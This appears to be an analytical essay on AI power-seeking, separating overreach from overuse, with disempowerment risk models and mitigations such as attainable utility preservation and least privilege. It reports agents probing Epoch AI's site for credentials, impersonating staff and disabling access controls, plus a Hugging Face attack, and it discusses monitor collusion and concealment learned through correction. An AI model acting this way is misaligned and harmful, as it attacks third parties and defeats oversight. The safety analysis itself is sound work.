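A test in October 2026 removed one of the uncertainties in the Hugging Face case, because no amount of access could have given the agents what they needed. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, told agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to retrieve the official answers to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but the problems did not exist. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, the company wanted to see whether an impossible task would lead the agents to act without authorisation, and repeatedly ordered them never to stop or give up.

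On October 20, about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, for administrator credentials and private evaluation records. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up and sent 487 messages, some under the names of real employees. Each agent averaged only about five requests a minute, which is a low rate for software, so the total is less alarming than it looks.

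Trajectory Labs then moved the test to a copy of the site. Some agents realised that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one. In later runs with no network connection, agents tried to switch off what looked like the control blocking their access, and succeeded in all three completed runs. Three runs are too few to establish a rate, since three successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 40%.

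According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. The company accepts that its procedure was at fault, partly because it had not obtained Epoch's permission. The agents overreached, since an order to keep trying does not authorise an attack on someone else's website. Epoch has not independently confirmed which model was involved, according to TecnoAndroid.

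This may not be a case of overuse, even though the extra access could not have helped. If the agents still believed that the answers existed, searching private records was a reasonable way to pursue the task. If they had realised that the answers did not exist, they might have kept going only because of the order. The order also removed the usual reason to stop, because giving up would itself have been a failure.

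An investigator could separate these explanations by leaving out the order in some runs and telling the agents in others that the problems were invented. If an agent knew there were no answers and was free to stop, but still looked for administrator credentials, it would be overusing power-seeking, unless it was seeking the credentials for another purpose.

The agents did sometimes find a use for access. According to TecnoAndroid, the researchers deliberately made a copy of the site vulnerable, and one agent obtained credentials there using a technique another agent had shared, then completed the task. The agent's overreach in that run was also effective power-seeking.

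An earlier case shows how a model can overreach by mistake. In May 2026, a Gemini model gained access to three outside websites during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, Google said that the model thought the sites were part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases. If that is right, the model misunderstood its limits rather than deliberately ignoring them. Clearer limits might have prevented these breaches, but they would not have been enough to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents knew they were acting outside their task.

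The Indian Express does not explain why the model stopped. It would be more reassuring if the model stopped because it recognised its mistake than because it had found everything it was searching for. The article also does not establish whether access to the sites helped the model with the test.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Did the extra power help with the task? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
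| InstrumentalEval | The models gained no power | None |
| Permitted shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* | Yes in one version, no in the other | Mostly optimal, with rare overuse |
| Useless keys in the grid game | No | Minor overuse |
| Palisade's shutdown experiments | Yes, by letting the model answer more questions | Overreach only if the model had clear instructions to allow shutdown |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No, but the agents had reason to think it might | Overreach, with overuse possible but unproven |
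| Gemini agents and Epoch AI | No on the real site, yes in one run on a copy | Overreach, with overuse only if the agents knew that the answers did not exist |
| Gemini test in May | Unknown | Overreach, apparently by mistake |

The classifications would change if the models had goals other than their tasks. For example, an agent that valued credentials for their own sake would have gained something it wanted at Hugging Face, so its problem would be intrinsic power-seeking. The reasons the agents gave were mostly about the scorer, but a model's written reasoning may not include everything that drives its behavior.

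None of the incidents involve overuse without overreach, but that is only weak evidence that it is rare. An agent that requests forty machines through an approved form, or takes a day to gather permissions it never uses, wastes money but breaks no rule, so people outside the company are unlikely to hear about it. Security staff look for access that an agent should not have, and journalists report attacks. To find overuse, someone would have to examine ordinary jobs that finished late or cost too much.

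### What the published record leaves out

Most public accounts of incidents have too little detail to sort in this way. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a list of harmful agent actions that the operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the list contained 59 publicly reported incidents by October 30, 2026. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% identified the exact model and version. Half of the disclosures came 70 days or more after the incident began.

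Without the root cause, nobody can tell whether an agent took access because it needed it, misunderstood its instructions or had a habit of doing so. The list also can't show how often agents overreach, because it leaves out the jobs in which they stayed within their limits.

The Hugging Face case is much better documented, but the record also has gaps. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as the outside researchers, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out what the company had still not disclosed. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers found that these copies made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading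 about, which could make the attackers' reasons look better than they were.

METR, which employs two of the three researchers, also published a report in May 2026 on the risks from leading companies' models. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary that may contain mistakes, states that no company found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in deployed systems, and that 25 of 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. If accurate, these findings fit the cases above, in which agents overreached to finish a particular task but showed little sign of building up power for the long term. They would not rule out overuse, since an agent can gather too much access even for a task that lasts an hour.

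The evidence is weakest on whether training caused the behavior. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running the models in similar situations and searching their training data for similar incidents. Researchers could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changed. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

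OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and OpenAI has said that agents did so during training. If the boards helped agents score well, training may have reinforced the habit of setting them up, and the agents could then have carried it into later tasks. This possibility is worth investigating because it would be the first step towards over-selection.

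But Tom's Hardware reports that the Gemini agents, which came from another company, also set up a message board in October. Agents from both companies had access to a shared software service and faced tasks they could not complete alone, so each group may have worked out for itself that a board would be useful. To test whether the models seek out other agents from habit or because they have worked out that it would help, researchers could give the same models easy tasks they can finish alone and see whether they still look for other agents.

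## Estimating what overuse adds to the risk of disempowerment, and reducing it

Most arguments that AI will disempower humanity, meaning that humans lose the ability to steer their own future, concern systems for which seizing power is the right choice given their goals. Overuse can raise the risk by leading other systems to seek power without good reason, but it can also lower the risk by making power-seeking clumsier. Nobody has measured the net effect, and the incidents of 2026 do not settle it, because they showed overreach much more clearly than overuse.

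### How overuse can raise the risk

A system with a harmless goal may seek power that it has no use for. Short, modest tasks normally offer some protection, because an agent with a four-hour job has no time to benefit from a takeover. But an agent that has learned to gather power at the start of every job does so without considering whether the power will be useful, so giving it a modest goal does not remove the habit.

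Deterrents also work less well on an AI that overuses power-seeking. In Carlsmith's framework, people can make an AI's peaceful options more attractive, or give its rogue plans greater downsides and a lower chance of success. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales points out that people would probably retaliate against an AI that used force, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, so the AI might do better to trade with them.

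This works on a system that compares its options. A system acting from habit doesn't compare them, and a system that values power for its own sake gives extra weight to the options that bring power. The employee in Carlsmith's example would rob her company only if her chance of success were above two thirds. If she also valued control of the payment system for its own sake, at 10 points, a 55% chance would be enough.

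Small acquisitions can also add up. Suppose 2,000 agents share a computing center with 10,000 machines. Each agent needs three machines, which leaves 4,000 for people. If every agent also keeps two spares, none are left, although no single agent has taken much. Bales compares this kind of effect to a plague of locusts stripping an area of plants, but he leaves open how likely it is, because that depends on how many systems interact.

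### How overuse can lower the risk

An agent that seeks power too early will usually fail, and its failure warns people. Suppose developers release three generations of a system, and an attempt to take over would succeed 1% of the time in the first generation, 10% in the second and 70% in the third. An agent that wants to take over, but only if its chance of success is above two thirds, waits until the third generation, when that chance is 70%.

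An agent that overuses power-seeking tries to gain power in every generation. If developers respond to half of its failures by fixing the system completely, its overall chance of success is about 22%. The early attempts add a little risk, but they make it likely that developers will fix the system before the third generation.

For a system whose goal gives it no reason to take over, overuse instead raises the risk from zero to 22%, because without the habit it would never try. With these invented numbers, overuse lowers the overall risk only if more than about 31% of systems would otherwise have waited for a good opportunity and then taken it. People who expect most advanced systems to have dangerous goals should therefore worry less about overuse than people who expect mostly harmless goals.

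The example leaves out the harm that failed attempts can do, such as the exposure of private data at Hugging Face. It also assumes that an early sign has a fair chance of leading to a correction in time. The unauthorised message boards had appeared by May, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

Overuse also makes a system worse at its job, which gives its owners a commercial reason to fix it even if they never think about safety. That reason is strongest when the overuse is expensive. Two spare machines per agent don't delay any work and may cost too little for anyone to investigate, yet they were enough to leave people without machines in the computing center.

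### Why power matters even when a system never uses it

Whether an AI that hoards power and leaves it idle is a threat depends on what disempowerment means. Bales starts from two senses of power. "Power-to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and "power-over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not.

The instrumental convergence thesis is mainly about power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it, as in Tarsney's pizza example. An AI's gain in power therefore does not by itself mean that humans have lost some. Bales distinguishes three ways in which they could lose it:

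- Domination: others have illegitimate power over them.
- Incapacitation: they lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, for instance because they cannot get food and shelter.
- Disenfranchisement: they lose influence over the shape of civilisation.

On one view that Bales discusses, people are dominated as soon as someone is able to control them illegitimately. An AI that held the credentials for a city's electricity supply, and answered to nobody, would therefore dominate the residents even if it never cut off the supply. A basketball coach also has power over a team, but this is not domination, because the players consent to it and it is used for their benefit. Bales accepts that some people will deny that an unused ability to control people disempowers them, and he concentrates on cases where AI systems exercise control.

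Idle power can incapacitate people more directly, because they can't use a machine that an agent controls, whether the agent is running it or holding it in reserve. This depends on whether the supply is limited. A new mining technology might give an AI more metal and also leave more for everyone else, but hoarding existing stocks would leave less for others.

Disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to losing the ability to steer the future. Bales thinks disenfranchisement and large-scale incapacitation are most plausible if AI systems have broad goals, which apply over long periods and large scales. A system that only has to advise on a share purchase within the next minute needs few resources and would gain little from running civilisation.

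Overuse weakens this reassurance because the power a system gathers no longer depends on what its goal requires. But if a system hoards resources without using them to direct events, people would lose influence over civilisation only if the hoard included what they need to make and carry out decisions, such as communications or energy.

Bales observes that weak AI systems could not control humans, while very strong ones might have little to gain from human labor and little to fear from human resistance. Controlling humans would then be useful only to systems in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. But a system that overused power-seeking because it valued control for its own sake would still have a motive to control humans, even if it was too capable to benefit from doing so.

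Bales doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably, and he considers the arguments for radical disempowerment speculative. His distinctions show that an AI system that hoards resources can harm people even if it has no plan to use them, but the harm depends on which resources it holds and whether people can take them back.

### What a slight motive for power changes

Training might leave a system with only a slight liking for power, mixed with stronger motives. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers such mixtures. A fitness-seeker is an AI that wants whatever leads training or developers to select it, or something close to that. One kind, the reward-seeker, wants a high reward on its current task. Another, the influence-seeker, wants to be the system that does the work after release, even if that means giving up reward.

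Redwood Research argues that developers would probably notice a pure reward-seeker early. They could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI control over its own training inside an isolated environment. An AI that cared only about immediate reward would set its reward to the maximum, even though it knew developers might then decide not to release it. The test works only if the AI believes the offer.

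Adding a slight wish for long-term power would hardly change this result, because the immediate reward would outweigh the wish. But it could substantially increase the risk of sabotage that pays off in later deployments. It could also increase the risk of collusion, in which a copy of a model assigned to monitor another copy lets an attack through.

For example, suppose an AI values a point of future power at 2% of a point of reward. In an honest test, it can gain 10 points of reward by giving up 100 points of future power, which it values at 2 points of reward. It takes the reward and reveals itself. Later, it can weaken a monitoring program and gain 20 points of future power, which it values at 0.4 points of reward. The risk of getting caught lowers its expected reward by only 0.1 points, so it goes ahead. If it placed no value on future power, it would have left the program alone.

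A weak motive therefore matters most where little else is at stake, and people often don't monitor those situations. This weakens the hope that overuse will be easy to detect. A strong and indiscriminate habit of seeking power is conspicuous, but a system with a slight preference for power could pass most tests and still take opportunities to gain it when doing so requires little sacrifice.

The preference could also grow stronger in its effect over time. Once an influence-seeker was securely in use, it would have little left to gain in the short term, so its longer-term wishes might affect its behavior more. Redwood Research also suspects that long-term goals would tend to prevail if a system reflected on its motives, because a system that wants immediate reward has little reason to make sure it keeps wanting it.

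These are arguments, not experimental results, and according to the essay it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. The same reasoning applies to good motives. A slight concern for honest work could determine what a system does when little reward is at stake, so the estimate depends on which weak motives remain after training.

### When correction teaches concealment

Developers who notice unwanted power-seeking will want to train it away. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warned that this could teach a system to seek power discreetly, and Redwood Research describes how that might happen. If developers train against an honest test, a reward-seeker may learn to disbelieve the offer. Repeatedly rejecting systems that grab reward openly could also favor influence-seekers, which avoid notice to stay in use.

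In the example with three generations, suppose that half of the developers' corrections only teach the system to wait until the third generation:

| Share of failures that lead to a correction | Chance of takeover if every correction works | Chance of takeover if half only teach waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | 22% | 47% |
| 90% | 3% | 37% |

If every correction works, responding to 90% of failures instead of 50% removes most of the remaining risk. If half of the corrections teach the system to hide its failures, the same increase lowers the risk only from 47% to 37%. In that case, finding out whether corrections work is more useful than making more of them.

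Developers can check by reserving some of their most reliable tests for evaluation rather than training. Redwood Research does not think this is enough, because other changes to training can also make a system better at avoiding detection. It recommends that developers work out why a correction improved a system's behavior. It also expects competition to make this hard. A company with a visibly misaligned model may have to choose between releasing it, training against the warning signs, and falling behind its rivals.

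### Making restraint score better

Over-selection should weaken if training includes tasks where seeking power reduces reward. Two papers from 2026 apply this remedy to the permissions of software agents.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes training tasks that offer an agent two kinds of tool. The standard tools have minimal permissions but suffice for the job, while the "risk" tools give broader access or bypass safeguards. The model first studies worked examples, then practises on new requests without any examples, so it has to learn restraint from feedback.

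*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) builds the cost of excess access into the reward. Among other terms, the reward contains

− 0.20P − 0.05U + 0.10H

where P measures access beyond what the task needs, U penalises long or repetitive sequences of actions, and H rewards correct escalation, which means seeking more access when the task really calls for it. The last term guards against the opposite error, in which penalties teach an agent never to ask for what it needs.

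Both methods still require someone to decide in advance how much is enough, which is easier for a list of software tools than for money or influence over colleagues. An agent might also learn to avoid tools with alarming permissions but still hoard everything else. Developers could test for this by training an agent to show restraint with machines and credentials, then checking whether it also shows restraint with money.

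### Penalising gains in general ability

Developers would not need to label every kind of excess if they could measure power itself and charge the agent for gaining it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method of this kind called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its real one. The agent does not pursue these goals, but pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could achieve them:

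R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible.
- ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
- Σ adds up the results for all the auxiliary goals.
- λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty counts.

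For example, suppose the agent with the traffic report can now request any number of machines at once, and earns 1 point if the report is on time. Its auxiliary goals are to edit a film and to sort photographs. With its current machine, it could earn 10 points on each auxiliary goal, and every additional machine would let it earn 2 more points on each.

Requesting one machine changes the total by 4, and 4/20 is 0.2. Requesting eight changes it by 32, and 32/20 is 1.6. With λ at 0.5, the agent scores 0.9 for one machine and 0.2 for eight, although the report is on time in both cases. If λ were 6, the agent would score −0.2 even for one machine, so it would do better to miss the deadline.

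Another weakness of the formula is that an agent could reduce the penalty by gaining power gradually. The denominator grows as the agent gains machines, so each further machine adds a smaller penalty. If the agent requests the eight machines one at a time, the penalties add up to about 1.0 instead of 1.6.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds where an agent could cause damage on the way to its goal, for instance by pushing a crate into a corner where it could never be retrieved. The auxiliary goals were random and unrelated to crates. The full version of AUP achieved the best outcome in all five worlds, and as few as five random goals were enough to avoid side effects.

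A simpler version disabled its own off-switch. It compared each action with doing nothing for a single step, and shutdown was two steps away. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with the experiments' discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1. The full version looked further ahead and compared staying on with being off, which made the difference much larger.

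A version that penalised only losses of ability also disabled the switch, because staying on causes no loss of ability. To restrain power-seeking, the penalty has to cover gains in ability too.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a single random auxiliary goal was enough for agents to complete their tasks and avoid many side effects. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the larger worlds were based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. These worlds are still far simpler than an office network.

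*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) identifies three limits of the original method. The method requires calculating the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will still do harm. The paper's alternative replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts the strength of the penalty as results come in.

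For language models, the first limit is the most serious, because nobody can calculate everything an agent with internet access could achieve. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a possible substitute. It uses text records of an agent's behavior to estimate its empowerment, meaning how much it can influence its surroundings. But Turner and colleagues had rejected empowerment as a basis for their penalty, because it depends too much on how one describes the agent's actions.

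A large enough reward can also outweigh any fixed penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids this by ranking a version of AUP above the reward for the task, and ranking deference to humans, access to the off-switch and truthfulness higher still. No amount of success at the task can make up for breaking a higher rule. This version of AUP also works when the agent cannot see the whole state of the world. But under a strict ranking, an agent doing ordinary work might refuse even the one machine it needs. The guarantees also depend on how accurately the system has learned each rule.

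### Limiting access, budget and time

Limits imposed from outside a system can restrain a habit even if no one knows its cause. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) describe the security principle of least privilege, which is to grant each request only the access it needs. They say companies almost never apply it to language models, because a single access point serves every user and request. They propose going beyond passwords and permissions to restrict how much of a model's internal computation a request can reach.

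Limiting the resources an agent can hold does not stop it from spending time trying to get more. Suppose the agent that has learned to grow for seven periods can never hold more than 3 units of computing capacity. In a ten-period job, it still spends seven periods trying to grow and then translates 9 books. It could have translated 21 if it had started translating as soon as it reached the limit. The limit protects other users, but the owner still gets less than half the work the agent could have done.

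Access that expires at the end of each job is particularly useful against hoarding, because agents can't keep it for the next job. When there are many agents, limiting each one is not enough. In the computing center, a limit of six machines per agent would have changed nothing, since each took only five. The operators would need to limit the total number of machines that agents can hold and reserve some for people.

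Tight limits meant to prevent overuse could instead encourage overreach if they make a job impossible and the agent has no approved way to ask for more or to stop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began looking for other routes when they were stuck on tasks that were usually impossible. Agents can also get around individual limits by pooling what they hold.

### Teaching how to do the task

Amodei pointed out that developers can teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve. The worked examples in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* do this for tool use by showing an agent comparing the permissions of different tools and asking whether a failure is temporary or means that the tool cannot do the job. An agent that learned this would retry a standard tool after a network error before using an administrator's tool.

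Developers can also reward each action separately. A Redwood Research essay discusses a method in which an overseer's approval of each action counts toward its reward. A request for a ninth machine could then lose points immediately, even if the report arrived on time. The essay suggests that this could favor systems that care about single actions over ones that care about the whole task. Such systems might be less dangerous, because taking over the world in one action would be nearly impossible.

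These methods still depend on supervisors recognising unnecessary requests, even when an agent gives a plausible reason for them, as Turner's hypothetical AI could have done for copying itself. A model can also learn to write down the right comparison without acting on it, so developers have to test its choices as well as its explanations.

### When seeking power really is the best option

Several of these measures help because the system is making a mistake by its own standard. They offer much less protection if seeking power would achieve its goal.

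| Measure | Against overuse | Against a system for which seeking power is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks where restraint scores better | Teaches the system when power is not worth having | Little help unless it also changes the goal, since the system can already tell these tasks apart |
| Penalty for gaining ability | Makes the habit costly during training | Helps if the system comes to care about the penalty, but otherwise gives it a reason to hide gains |
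| Limits on access, budget and time | Contain the habit | Help until the system finds a way around them |
| Teaching methods | Replaces the habit with a better one | Helps if the system values the method itself and not only its results |
| Better alternatives and stronger deterrents | Little effect on a fixed habit | Help if takeover is risky enough |

Bostrom describes an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Training it on short jobs where extra machines are useless would teach it to stop gathering machines in short jobs, but not when pursuing its real goal, which has no deadline. Preventing it from attempting a takeover would require a different goal, a strong dislike of what a takeover involves, or circumstances in which a takeover was unlikely to work.

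Measures against overuse could make such a system more dangerous. In the example with three generations, clumsy early attempts gave developers a chance to discover and fix a dangerous goal, which kept the risk at 22%. If developers trained away the clumsiness but left the goal in place, the system would wait, and the risk would rise to 70%. A fall in incidents after such training is therefore reassuring only if developers also have evidence about the system's goals.
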